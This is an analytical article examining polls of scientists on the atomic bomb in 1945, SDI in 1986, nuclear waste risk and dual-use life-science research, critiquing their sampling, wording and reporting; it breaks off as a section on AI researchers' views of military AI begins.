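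Arneson is the better witness on this point because he worked for the committee in Washington, while Compton and Daniels, in Chicago, knew first-hand only that they had sent the papers off. He was not neutral, as he was writing in 1946, when the War Department was preparing its answer to questions about the petitions. He also wrongly said that Szilard's final version asked that the bomb not be used in the war. But his account fits the dates, since Truman was out of the country from 6 July until 7 August, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima.

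It is harder to say whether Stimson read the results. The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Szilard Petition* says that neither he nor Truman saw the petition before Hiroshima. If the poll was in the same bundle, they probably didn't see it before then either. Stimson had about five days to read it, but neither Kirstein nor Morton describes him doing so.

Atomic Archive says that Groves "sat on" the papers, and *On July 4, 1945* says that he "squelched" the poll. The delay is well documented, but his reason for it is not. Groves may simply have been waiting for Stimson to return. But he could presumably have sent the papers to Harrison, who chaired the Interim Committee when Stimson was away and had told Stimson about the Franck Report in June. Groves distrusted Szilard, so deliberate delay is plausible, although nobody has produced an order or a letter that proves it.

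Faster delivery might have made no difference. Morton writes that by the end of 1944 the military had drawn up a list of possible targets in Japan and trained a bomber squadron for the mission. The Interim Committee and the Scientific Panel had both given their advice in June. On 26 July, two days after Compton's letter, the Potsdam Declaration threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention an atomic weapon. Wellerstein writes that nobody told Truman that a demonstration was an option. Truman probably did not know about the poll, and it had no visible effect on his decision.

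### Later versions of the result

A garbled story circulated before the figures became public. In August 1946 H. N. MacCracken, a former head of Vassar College, told a meeting of scientists at Oxford that doubtful colleagues had sent a round robin to Truman at Potsdam. According to *ATOMIC BOMB*, a newspaper report of the speech digitised by Papers Past, he added that Truman replied to Compton and left the decision to him. If Truman never saw the Chicago papers, they could not have led to such an exchange. The story may have grown out of Washington's request for Compton's opinion on the bomb, which did not invite him to make the decision.

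Compton and Daniels published the votes in 1948, so summaries can be checked against them. Morton wrote that "about two thirds" of those polled had voted for a preliminary demonstration, on a military objective or in an uninhabited place, and that the rest were divided between all-out use and no use. The closest match is the combined 72% for options 2 and 3, so his fraction is a little low. He may have confused it with Daniels's estimate that two thirds of the staff had voted. He also doesn't mention that the 16 voters for option 4, who opposed military use, agreed with the majority that the government should demonstrate the bomb's power first.

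Morton's dates are a more serious problem. He put the poll at about the time of the Franck Report, which was finished on 11 June, and wrote that Stimson then referred "these views" to the Scientific Panel. This implies that the panel, the government's leading scientific advisers, considered the Chicago votes before it rejected a technical demonstration. But the panel reported on 16 June, and Daniels did not take the poll until July.

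Atomic Archive makes the opposite complaint, that "somehow the figures were manipulated to suggest" that 87% favoured some sort of military use. The figure is the sum of the votes for options 1, 2 and 3, though it would be fair to object to the label. An official who reported "87% for military use" without saying that most of these voters wanted a demonstration and another chance for surrender first would have given a false impression, even though the figure is correct. Atomic Archive's own summary is also selective. It gives the percentages for options 1 and 2 but omits option 3, the second most popular, in which full use could also follow a demonstration.

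The journalist Greg Mitchell, who wrote *On July 4, 1945*, probably took his figure of over 80% for a demonstration "only" from the combined 83% for options 2, 3 and 4. But 108 of those 124 voters chose an option that led to full use if Japan refused to surrender, so the 83% should not be cited as a vote against using the bomb on Japan.

The Foreign Policy In Focus article relies on the 15% who chose option 1. It notes how few scientists backed "unequivocal use" and infers that policymakers took the answers "under advisement" at best. "Unequivocal" describes option 1 reasonably well, and better than Ptak's statement that 15% wanted the bombs dropped "straight-away", because the option did not mention timing. The inference about policymakers is weaker because it suggests that they saw the results and gave them little weight, whereas the President almost certainly never received them.

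In 2008 Ptak posted the five options as an online poll. His *HOW TO USE THE BOMB Poll, 1945* (2008) reports 2,082 answers by 23 August, with 26% for option 1 and 37% for option 2. These answers are not comparable with those of 1945, because anyone who found the poll could answer it, including readers of Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008), and everyone who answered knew how the war had ended.

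## Polls of physicists on missile defence in 1986

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to find out whether the United States could defend itself against nuclear missiles. Its official name became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though many people called it "Star Wars". According to *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989), a book critical of the programme, Reagan wanted to protect the population as well as missile bases and hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

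There were three polls of American scientists on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1986. A polling firm telephoned physicists, a retired physicist wrote to every member of the National Academy of Sciences, and an institute at Cornell University surveyed the Academy members in relevant fields. The Academy's members are among the country's most eminent scientists. All three polls found more doubt or opposition than support, but some of the results are more reliable than others.

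### Research, testing and deployment

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that campaigned against SDI, paid for the first poll. Thousands of scientists had already signed petitions against the programme, but UCS wanted to capture the full range of opinion among physicists, so it hired Peter D. Hart Research Associates to question a random sample. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, published in June 1986, Hart interviewed 549 members of the American Physical Society, drawn from its 1985 directory, by telephone for about 25 minutes each.

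These physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%. The magazine described this as opposition of nearly two to one. Their answers varied greatly with the stage of the programme.

| Stage of SDI | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

Hart's questions let physicists accept one stage and reject the next, whereas two of the options in the Chicago poll of 1945 had tied a demonstration to later use. The first and last rows of the table imply that at least 39% of the physicists supported laboratory research but opposed deployment.

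An opponent of SDI could truthfully say that physicists rejected it by 62% to 23%, and a supporter that they backed it by 77% to 21%. The supporter's figure seems more relevant in that SDI was still a research programme in 1986. Lakoff and York thought its technologies were at least ten to fifteen years from being candidates for deployment. But the 77% endorsed only a small part of the programme's work. Hart's question concerned *basic* research, and Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of the SDI office, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic.

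Opponents of testing led by six points, but chance can produce a lead of about eight points in a sample of 549, so the poll does not show which side had more support among physicists. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to research new kinds of defence, but the two governments disagreed about how much development and testing it permitted. Some physicists may have opposed tests to protect the treaty, whatever they thought of the technology.

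Two thirds of the physicists thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, but a plurality thought a missile defence could probably protect hardened military targets such as missile silos. They agreed, by 83% to 11%, that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures even if the United States built a system that worked against existing weapons. Worden complained that physicists wrongly believed the programme was meant to produce a perfect defence. Reagan had encouraged that belief by talking of protecting people and making nuclear weapons obsolete.

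Hostility to Reagan does not explain these results well. Of those polled, 47% approved of his general performance and 50% disapproved. Pluralities approved of other weapons, including the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber.

The main strength of Hart's survey is that it selected physicists at random, but Physics Today gives no response rate, so the largest possible effect of non-response cannot be calculated. For the 62% who opposed deployment to be certain to form a majority of the physicists Hart tried to reach, about 81% of those physicists would have had to take part. Henry Kendall, the chairman of UCS, gave a margin of error of 4 points in Physics Today's *Letters* (1987), but that figure does not account for non-response.

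Kendall was replying to a reader, Paul Suni, who had objected that UCS mailed questionnaires to the public together with letters attacking SDI. One of the letters called Reagan's plan a "futile fantasy". Kendall answered that UCS never published the results of these mailings and used them only for internal guidance. He accepted that self-selected replies have no statistical validity.

### Shurcliff's letter to the Academy

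William Shurcliff did publish the results of a similar mailing. He was a retired Harvard physicist who had been senior editor of the official report on the Manhattan Project. In March 1986 he wrote to all 1,505 US residents in the Academy's directory.

Shurcliff (1986) made clear in his letter which answer he hoped for and how he would use it. He began by saying that he and many of his physicist colleagues thought SDI "doomed to failure". If most Academy members agreed, he wrote, the President, Congress and the public should know. He added that seventeen years earlier he had written to the members about the sonic boom of a planned supersonic airliner, and that their replies had helped him press Congress to stop the project.

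Shurcliff's first question was whether SDI would provide an effective shield against a surprise attack by several thousand warheads, adding in brackets that the attack might come on a stormy night with tens of thousands of decoys. The second was whether SDI would prevent an enemy from delivering atomic bombs by other methods, such as smuggling them ashore in lobster boats or bribing a customs officer. A keen supporter of SDI could have answered no to that question, since a missile shield is not meant to stop smuggled bombs. The third concerned short-range attacks on England, France and West Germany. After these three questions, Shurcliff asked for the member's overall attitude, on a five-point scale from "strongly for" to "strongly against". Respondents had just considered three ways in which the programme might fail, which may have pushed their answers towards opposition.

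The form also had a line for a signature. *Physics Today* reports that Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defense, had told a Senate committee that he was not keen to fund people who were "outspoken" in rejecting the department's aims. A critic with a Pentagon grant therefore had a reason not to reply, while a supporter of SDI may have thrown the letter away because of its first sentence. Victoria Sackett, an editor at the magazine *Public Opinion*, said that Shurcliff's known bias, his stated purpose and the self-selected replies would all skew the result, though it was hard to say in which direction.

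Shurcliff received 530 replies, a response rate of 35%. Of the members who replied, 461 were against SDI overall, 20 were for it, and 49 were neutral or gave no view.

### The Cornell survey

Three Cornell scientists, Peter Stein, Steven Soter and George Lewis, had planned a poll of Academy members before they heard about Shurcliff's. They decided a more rigorous poll was still worth doing, raised $8,000 and gave the work to the Cornell Institute for Social and Economic Research, which surveyed members in the physical sciences, mathematics and engineering.

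As Physics Today reported in January 1987, the institute sent out the questionnaire with a neutral covering letter and followed it with a reminder card a week later. Those who had not replied received a second copy and then a third by certified mail. This produced a response rate of 62%, below the institute's minimum of two thirds. Its staff then telephoned the remaining members and persuaded enough of them to raise the rate to 74%.

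Many of those who never answered had died or were out of the country. Others said they had lost touch with research and no longer considered themselves part of the scientific community. Another 59 refused, some because they disdained social science and some because they disliked the questionnaire. Those who disliked it were evenly split over whether it was blatantly for or against SDI, which pleased Robert McGinnis, the institute's director. This split suggests that the wording was fairly balanced, though the evidence comes from only some of the 59.

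Of those who replied, 78% rated the prospects of building a successful missile defence in the next 25 years as poor or extremely poor, and 4% rated them as better than even. According to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*, a successful defence had to be "survivable and cost effective at the margin". This meant that it could withstand an attack on itself, and that adding to it would cost less than the extra missiles an enemy would need to overcome the addition. A scientist who expected the system to work, but only at ruinous expense, would therefore have had to rate its prospects as poor. Physics Today shortened the test to "survivable and effective", which leaves out the cost.

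The Scientist says that the institute "polled 663 members", which could mean that 663 people received the questionnaire or that 663 returned it. Probably 663 received it, because the same sentence reports the results as percentages of "respondents". In that case, about 490 members answered. If 663 answered, the institute must have written to about 900. The non-response bounds are the same either way.

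### What the missing answers could change

The table gives the non-response bounds for the two Academy polls.

| Result | Share of respondents | Range for everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Shurcliff: against SDI | 87% | 31–95% |
| Shurcliff: for SDI | 4% | 1–66% |
| Cornell: prospects poor or extremely poor | 78% | 58–84% |
| Cornell: prospects better than even | 4% | 3–29% |
| Cornell: cut the annual budget to $1.5 billion or less | 60% | 44–70% |

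Shurcliff's respondents were more one-sided than Cornell's, but his poll proves less. If all 975 members who did not reply had supported SDI, two thirds of the Academy would have been in favour. Hardly anyone would believe that, but his figures alone can't rule it out. They do establish, as a petition would, that 461 members of the Academy opposed SDI.

In May 1985 the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that more than 700 Academy members had signed a UCS appeal for a total ban on testing and deploying space weapons. If all of them were among the 1,505 people Shurcliff wrote to, and all would have called themselves opponents of SDI, the lower bound would rise from 31% to about 47%. But some signers may have wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union without objecting to SDI in the meantime, so 47% is not a firm minimum.

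In the Cornell survey, 58% of the members asked would have rated SDI's prospects as poor even if every non-respondent had disagreed. The true minimum is probably higher, because this calculation counts any non-respondents who had died as disagreeing. If the institute wrote to 663 people, and the 59 who refused were the only non-respondents who were alive, reachable and still active in science, the minimum would be 70%. The majority for cutting the budget is less certain, because support could be as low as 44%.

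The Cornell result also makes it more likely that Shurcliff's figures reflected real opinion in the Academy. But the two polls surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Shurcliff's included Academy members in every field and asked whether they supported or opposed SDI. Cornell's main question was about the chance of success, and a scientist can think a project is unlikely to succeed and still want the government to try it.

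### How the results were reported

*The Scientist* described the Cornell figures as "overwhelming" opposition to SDI, although the 78% had only judged that a system was unlikely to meet certain conditions within 25 years. The 60% who wanted a smaller budget came closer to opposing the programme, but a limit of $1.5 billion a year would still have funded research.

The reports of Hart's survey also differ. According to Physics Today, two thirds of the physicists thought it "improbable" that SDI could defend the population. A news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) says that 67% thought it "very unlikely", which is a stronger judgement. Neither article gives the answer options, so it is unclear which phrase is closer to what the physicists chose. The newspaper also does not mention the physicists' support for laboratory research.

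John Kogut, a physics professor at the University of Illinois who campaigned against SDI, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that 98% of Academy members "in fields relevant to SDI" thought it could not effectively defend the US population if the Soviets tried to overwhelm it. He doesn't name the survey, but his description of the members fits Cornell's.

The 98% cannot come from the question about the next 25 years, because 4% of respondents rated the prospects as better than even, leaving at most 96% who were less hopeful. Kogut was probably quoting the answers to another Cornell question, about a determined Soviet attack, which neither Physics Today nor The Scientist reports.

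If so, he should have written "respondents" instead of "members". Only 74% of the members asked responded, so we can be sure only that about 73% of them gave that answer. His figure also covers only a Soviet attempt to overwhelm the defence, which is the hardest case. Quoting it as "98% of scientists doubted SDI" misrepresents it as a judgement of the whole programme.

### The boycott pledge

Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois collected signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from the SDI office. Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. Kogut said the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986).

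The pledge's organisers, unlike those of most petitions, knew how many people could have signed. Physics Today reported, for example, that 53 of the 73 faculty members in the Illinois physics department had signed by the end of September 1985. The 57% therefore works like a lower bound on agreement with the pledge, because some of the other 43% may have agreed without signing. Signing also meant giving up a possible source of research money. On the other hand, some may have signed because their colleagues did, and the organisers chose which departments to emphasise.

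Most of the faculty in these departments refused to take part in SDI research, while only 21% of Hart's physicists opposed basic laboratory research. These figures are not directly comparable, because the pledge covered all SDI funding, whereas Hart asked only about basic research, and the American Physical Society also had members outside the leading university departments. Scientists in industrial and national laboratories usually had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Critics of SDI in these laboratories circulated a separate letter asking Congress to limit the program to exploratory research, which did not commit the signers to refuse funds.

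James Ionson, chief scientist at the SDI office, dismissed the pledge, saying that most signers worked in fields "not germane" to SDI. An office spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that its university programme had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. The boycott had therefore not left the programme short of applicants, though some may have applied because they needed money rather than because they supported SDI.

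Supporters of SDI also had a list of signers. The Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World had about 90 in the spring of 1986, roughly half of them physicists. The committee said it was confident that thousands of other scientists and engineers agreed, but 90 signatures are too few to support that claim.

### Seitz's objection

Frederick Seitz headed the pro-SDI committee. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987) describes him as a former president of both the American Physical Society and the Academy. On 10 November 1986, soon after the Cornell results came out, his committee attacked the poll in a press release, saying that the respondents lacked the "understanding and experience" to judge SDI. Seitz wondered how many of the critics had taken part in the research or appreciated how seriously the Soviet Union was working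 on missile defences.

Stein conceded to Physics Today that the survey had not asked specifically about Soviet missile defence programmes. It had asked which country was ahead in the relevant technologies, and respondents overwhelmingly said the United States. On the point about experience, he said it was common to ask distinguished scientists for a general opinion of work they were not directly involved in.

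Stein's second answer is rather weak. People often ask eminent scientists about work outside their own research, but that does not show the answers are good. He could have argued that many doubts about SDI didn't depend on inside knowledge. Whether an enemy can add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors is partly a question of general physics and engineering. Seitz's argument was stronger on the details of particular devices, since scientists in the programme may have known of results outsiders had not seen.

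Seitz's test would also have skewed a poll in favour of SDI. If only people who had worked on the programme could answer, everyone who had signed the boycott would be excluded because of their opinion. The remaining group might include a higher proportion of experts, but also of people whose salaries or grants came from SDI. Seitz did not apply this test to his own side either, since his committee claimed the support of thousands of scientists and engineers without saying how many had worked on SDI.

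In Hart's survey, opposition to SDI was strongest among the physicists who said they knew the most about it, and only 9% said they knew little or hardly anything. This is some evidence that opposition did not come mainly from ignorance. But the physicists rated their own knowledge, and some may have read a lot about SDI because they already opposed it. Reading about a programme is also different from working on it, which was the experience Seitz had in mind.

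Political and strategic beliefs may also have shaped physicists' technical judgements. *The scientists' opposition to SDI* examines the link between scientists' technical doubts and their strategic objections to missile defence. It notes that scientists had helped to develop a theory of arms control in which each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. A physicist who accepted that theory had a reason to oppose SDI even if it worked, and perhaps to look harder for its flaws. But scientists who disliked relying on the threat of retaliation had a reason to be hopeful about the technology.

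### A test on nuclear waste

The published results of the Hart and Cornell polls do not separate scientists who had worked on SDI from the rest. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers by field and employer, but the survey was about nuclear waste.

The answers almost certainly come from a survey that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues described two years earlier in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, which has the same number of scientists and thanks Barke for his help. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, funded that work. The researchers drew a random sample of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, from its sections for physics, chemistry, geology, engineering, biology and medicine. They sent a letter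 announcing the survey, then the questionnaire, and a second copy to people who had not replied within three weeks. Of 1,513 people, 1,011 (67%) answered.

The scientists rated the risk of each stage of nuclear waste management from 1, "extreme risk", to 5, "no risk". On average, they rated permanent storage 3.16, which is safer than the 2.26 given by the public in a telephone survey in the same two states. But their views varied, with about 25% seeing extreme risk or a lot of risk in permanent storage and 43% seeing slight risk or none.

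Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that part of this disagreement was related to the scientists' fields. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and wanted stricter environmental management. It isn't obvious which group was better qualified, because physicists and engineers may know more about whether a container will leak, while life scientists may know more about what radiation from a leak does to people. A pollster who counted only one group as experts would have got a different result.

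The fields also differed partly over values. Life scientists objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented to them, and knowing more about radiation or storage would not settle that disagreement.

Perceived risk also varied by employer, independently of field. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, which also surveyed members of the association in Colorado and New Mexico, found that women saw substantially more nuclear risk than men. Different levels of scientific training did not explain the gap.

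Several things could explain the difference between employers. Scientists in federal and private laboratories may have had more practical experience of nuclear materials and found them easier to manage than outsiders supposed. People who thought nuclear technology dangerous may have avoided such jobs. Or working for an organisation with a stake in nuclear energy may have made its risks seem smaller. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanations are right.

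The first explanation would support Seitz's position, because it suggests that people with direct experience give better answers. If either of the other two is right, a poll restricted to insiders would mostly measure who chose the work or how it changed their opinions. The nuclear waste survey doesn't show which explanation applies to SDI, which involved a different technology and a military opponent, but it gives reason to doubt that insiders and outsiders differ only in how much they know.

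The scientists' party politics seem to have mattered less. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology helped predict how state legislators saw the risks of nuclear waste, but not how scientists did. They warned against treating their results as a referendum on nuclear waste, partly because fixed answer options confine highly educated respondents the most. The scientists complained about the questions more than any other group in the study.

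The Cornell institute could have asked members whether they had worked on missile defence and published separate results for those who had and those who had not. Seitz would have had little to object to if the two groups had given similar answers, and if their answers had differed, he and Stein could at least have argued about why.

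## Life scientists on the misuse of their research

*Dual-use research* is research that scientists do for a beneficial purpose but others could misuse to cause harm. For example, a study of how a disease spreads may help doctors contain an outbreak and may also help a terrorist start one.

The Chicago scientists voted on the use of one weapon in one war, and the physicists polled in 1986 gave their views on one defence programme. Life scientists seldom face a single decision like these. Thousands of laboratories decide separately which experiments to do, whom to work with and what to publish, and terrorists would not consult them before misusing their research. Pollsters have therefore mostly asked life scientists about their own conduct and the rules they would accept. Respondents have a personal interest in both, because they are describing their own behaviour and judging rules they would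 have to follow.

### A ballot on advising the Army

Some microbiologists once voted on a more specific question. In the 1960s the American Society for Microbiology had a committee that advised the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its members needed security clearance, and its conclusions were secret. In December 1967 the officers of the society's Northern California Branch proposed a resolution to dissolve the committee.

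About 50 of the branch's 250 or so members came to the meeting. According to the resolution's opponents, the vote on a motion to refer it to a study group was tied at 19 to 19, and the acting chairman broke the tie in favour of the motion. The secretary-treasurer then said he had been too busy counting hands to vote, and his vote defeated the motion by 20 to 19. The members agreed to hold a postal vote of the whole branch on the resolution.

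Members could only accept or reject the resolution as a whole. Besides dissolving the committee, it declared that any microbiological research might be applied to biological warfare, opposed secrecy in defence research and called for a new, open committee. One member, Bessie May, objected to the resolution's moral and political content and proposed one that would only dissolve the committee, but the ballot did not include that option.

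In other ways the branch ran its vote well. It sent members arguments from both sides. Each member sealed their vote in an unmarked brown envelope, then put it in a white one and signed that, so the officers could check who had voted without learning how they voted. An amendment also required the branch to tell the national society how many members it had asked, as well as the votes for and against.

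Voting closed on 19 January 1968, but the branch's ballot papers do not include the result. According to *ASM and Biological Arms Control* (2016), the national dispute died down in 1970, when the society's Council approved a statement on non-secrecy. Openness had been one of the resolution's aims, but there is no evidence that the Californian vote influenced the Council.

### Who received the 2007 survey

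Forty years later, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed life scientists about dual-use research. They published the results as *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (National Research Council, 2009).

The organisers wanted the opinions of life scientists working in the United States, but no complete list of them exists. They used the membership of AAAS instead, according to *Approach*, the methods chapter of the National Research Council's report. It had 64,787 members in the life sciences, but only 24,194 had given it a working e-mail address. The organisers drew 10,000 names from these, spaced evenly through the list from a random starting point.

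AAAS sent an announcement, an invitation and six reminders between August and October 2007. Of the 10,000 addresses, 284 did not work. The questionnaire was opened by 2,713 people, of whom 1,954 answered at least part of it and 1,570 finished. The response rate was about 16%, or 20% including partial answers. AAAS staff said 5 to 10% was common for their long web surveys, but the Cornell survey of 1986 had reached 74% by sending certified letters and telephoning those who still had not replied.

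The organisers of the 2007 survey could not follow people up in this way. To protect anonymity, AAAS cut the link between its members' names and their replies, so nobody could tell who had not answered or how they differed from those who had. AAAS could have kept a separate list of who had replied without losing anonymity, as the Californian microbiologists' two envelopes show.

### Changes in the scientists' own work

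One of the first questions was whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research for fear that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. They could tick all that applied from a list of nine changes. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 260 of the 1,744 who answered, or 15%, had made at least one.

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
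| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved away from a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

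The total surprised most members of the committee that oversaw the analysis. It would also have surprised most people at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008, where 43 of 59 guessed by a show of hands that fewer than ten US life scientists had taken such action. The low response rate doesn't make their guess more plausible, because 260 people said they had taken such action and nonrespondents could only add to that number.

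It is less certain what those people did. The question set no time limit or threshold of seriousness, so a scientist who had once avoided a subject in conversation could count the same as one who had given up a line of research. Some scientists may have exaggerated to seem responsible, and others may have kept quiet for the same security reasons that had made them change their work.

The journals of the American Society for Microbiology offer a partial check. They had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems, and authors had modified only four. Two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full details of their methods. These counts are consistent with the 38 respondents who had modified a manuscript, because the journals could count only changes made after submission, and a cautious author might remove a passage before any editor saw it.

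Some answers that the committee could check were wrong. Sixteen percent of respondents said they belonged to a scientific society whose code of conduct covered dual-use research. Of these respondents, 85 named AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

The changes in conduct were not necessarily improvements. Some respondents wrote hostile comments about foreign scientists, and the committee worried that this hostility might explain some of the broken collaborations. Some of the changes may also have been partly a response to government rules. The committee wrote that scientists had acted even without such rules, but the government already regulated work with "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins.

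### Self-governance and mandatory rules

The respondents generally preferred rules that scientists would apply themselves. The table gives some results from the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, with the key word from each question in their *Final Questionnaire*.

| Measure | Key word | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researchers make the first assessment of their own work | should | 87% |
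| Scientific societies have codes of conduct | should | 82% |
| Institutions provide mandatory training | should | 55% |
| Greater restrictions on access to specific agents or toxins | requires | 47% |
| Certification of researchers | requires | 42% |
| Scientists take an oath | should | 38% |
| Greater federal oversight | needs | 26% |
| Restrictions on publishing findings | requires | 21% |

Differences in wording could explain part of the gap between 87% and 21%, though probably not most of it, since only 26% wanted more federal oversight when asked more directly. For most forms of self-governance, respondents said whether people or institutions *should* do something. For restrictions on access and publication, and for certification, they said whether preventing a threat to national security *requires* the measure, so a scientist who thought certification sensible but not essential could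 truthfully disagree. In its summary table, the committee reworded these items with "should", which hides the difference.

The committee concluded that a majority favoured self-governance "rather than" more mandatory government regulation, but respondents rated each measure separately and were never asked to choose between them. Those who wanted more federal oversight also tended to want scientists and institutions to do more. Fewer than half of respondents (46%) opposed more federal oversight, while 26% supported it and 27% were neutral or had no opinion. A majority (55%) supported one compulsory measure, mandatory training.

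The committee also reported opposition to "licensing of scientists", although the questionnaire did not cover it. The organisers had asked about licensing *equipment*, which 21% supported, and *certifying* researchers, which twice as many supported.

Respondents also had a reason to answer strategically. They read on the questionnaire's opening page that federal agencies were considering new policies and that the organisers would share the results with policymakers. A scientist who feared regulation could have backed codes of conduct hoping to avoid something stricter. One respondent wrote that if scientists did not regulate themselves and something went wrong, the government would regulate them by force.

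### Were worried scientists more likely to reply?

The next table gives the non-response bounds for the 9,716 people with working addresses. Anyone who skipped a question counts as missing.

| Result | Share of those who answered | Range for everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researchers should assess their own work first | 87% | 15–98% |
| Opposed greater federal oversight | 46% | 8–91% |
| Supported greater federal oversight | 26% | 4–88% |
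| Had changed their own work | 15% | 3–85% |

Even the 87% does not guarantee a majority of those asked, which would have required about 58% of them to answer the question. The real figures are unlikely to be near these limits. Some people probably deleted the e-mail because, as the committee suggested, they mistook it for a request to renew their membership. Their failure to respond would not bias the results, because it had nothing to do with their views on bioterrorism.

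However, scientists close to the subject seem to have replied more often. Microbiologists made up 6% of the sample but 10% of the respondents who gave their field. About a quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, although the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of US life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. The committee suggested several other explanations for this gap, including that the question covered past work, even from before registration became compulsory, and that some respondents may not have known which agents were on the list. But it acknowledged that people who had worked with these agents may also have been more willing to answer.

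This matters for the 15%, because 24% of those who had worked with select agents had changed their research, compared with 11% of those who had not. If only 10% of the respondents had worked with select agents, and the two groups had behaved as reported, the 15% would fall to about 12%. Over-representation of this group therefore cannot explain much of the result. This rough correction does not, however, account for worried scientists replying more often within each group.

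Another imbalance probably had the opposite effect, lowering the overall share of respondents who had changed their work. Academics seem to have been over-represented, and only 12% of them had made changes, compared with 19% of respondents in industry and 21% in government.

For opinions about rules, even the direction of any bias is unclear. The committee suggested that scientists accustomed to select-agent regulation might be both more likely to reply and more willing to accept oversight, which would make support look too high. But scientists who dreaded new regulation had just as good a reason to reply.

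### The committee's caveats and its conclusions

The National Research Council appointed the committee only after others had written the questionnaire and chosen whom to survey, so the committee could not fix the problems in the design. It wrote in the summary that the results "should not be generalized to the general population of U.S. life scientists", and in the chapter on methods it called them a source of hypotheses rather than conclusions.

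The committee did not always limit its conclusions to the respondents. The same summary says that "a basis of support exists within the U.S. scientific community" for measures that could lead to self-governance, a belief the committee said rested on its own analysis as well as on the survey. The summary also says there "may be" considerable support for self-governance, but the concluding chapter says there "is."

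Some short accounts of the survey were worded more carefully than that chapter. The publisher's online description of *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* kept the "may be". The Academies' press release, which Phys.org reposted as *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), refers to life scientists in its headline, but its text identifies the sample as AAAS members.

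The summary also gave an incomplete picture of how much risk respondents saw. On average, they put the chance that dual-use research would help bring about an act of bioterrorism within five years at 28%, but the median, which appears only in the results chapter, was 10%.

### Two later surveys

More recent polls have covered smaller groups and had higher response rates. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a 2024 survey about the management of dual-use research and of work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The survey went to 1,096 people who were affiliated with a biosafety association or listed as contacts for institutional biosafety committees. Of these, 541 (49%) answered at least in part, and the researchers then excluded 21 from outside the United States. The respondents probably know the rules better than most laboratory scientists, but many of them were assessing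 a system they help to run.

For *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked 347 researchers at one leading American university to complete a questionnaire early in 2022, and 183 (53%) replied. They discarded 56 replies because the respondents had rushed or failed an attention check, which left 127.

Greene and his colleagues asked respondents how often they considered a given risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community *should* consider it. Only 2 of 31 said they considered deliberate misuse at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. Among those below faculty rank, the most common answer was that they never or almost never thought about misuse in their laboratory. Yet 82% of those asked agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it.

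These admissions are in one respect stronger evidence than the reports of changes from 15% of respondents in 2007. People who want to look responsible will overstate their care, so they have little reason to invent a failure. But the same wish could lead them to set the standard too high, which would exaggerate the gap. The numbers are also very small, because the researchers divided the 127 respondents among four versions of the questionnaire. Most respondents thought that their own laboratory could do little or no harm even if they were careless, so some may have thought that a typical scientist should worry about misuse more often than they needed to themselves.

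## AI researchers on military uses of AI

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to develop software that recognises objects in images. Google decided not to renew the contract, and the press wrote of a rift between the technology industry and the Pentagon. Soon afterwards, two surveys covered AI specialists' views on military work more generally. Both are too old to show what researchers thought in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. But they show how much the answers depend on which military use respondents are asked about and what they are asked to do about it.

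### Two samples of AI specialists

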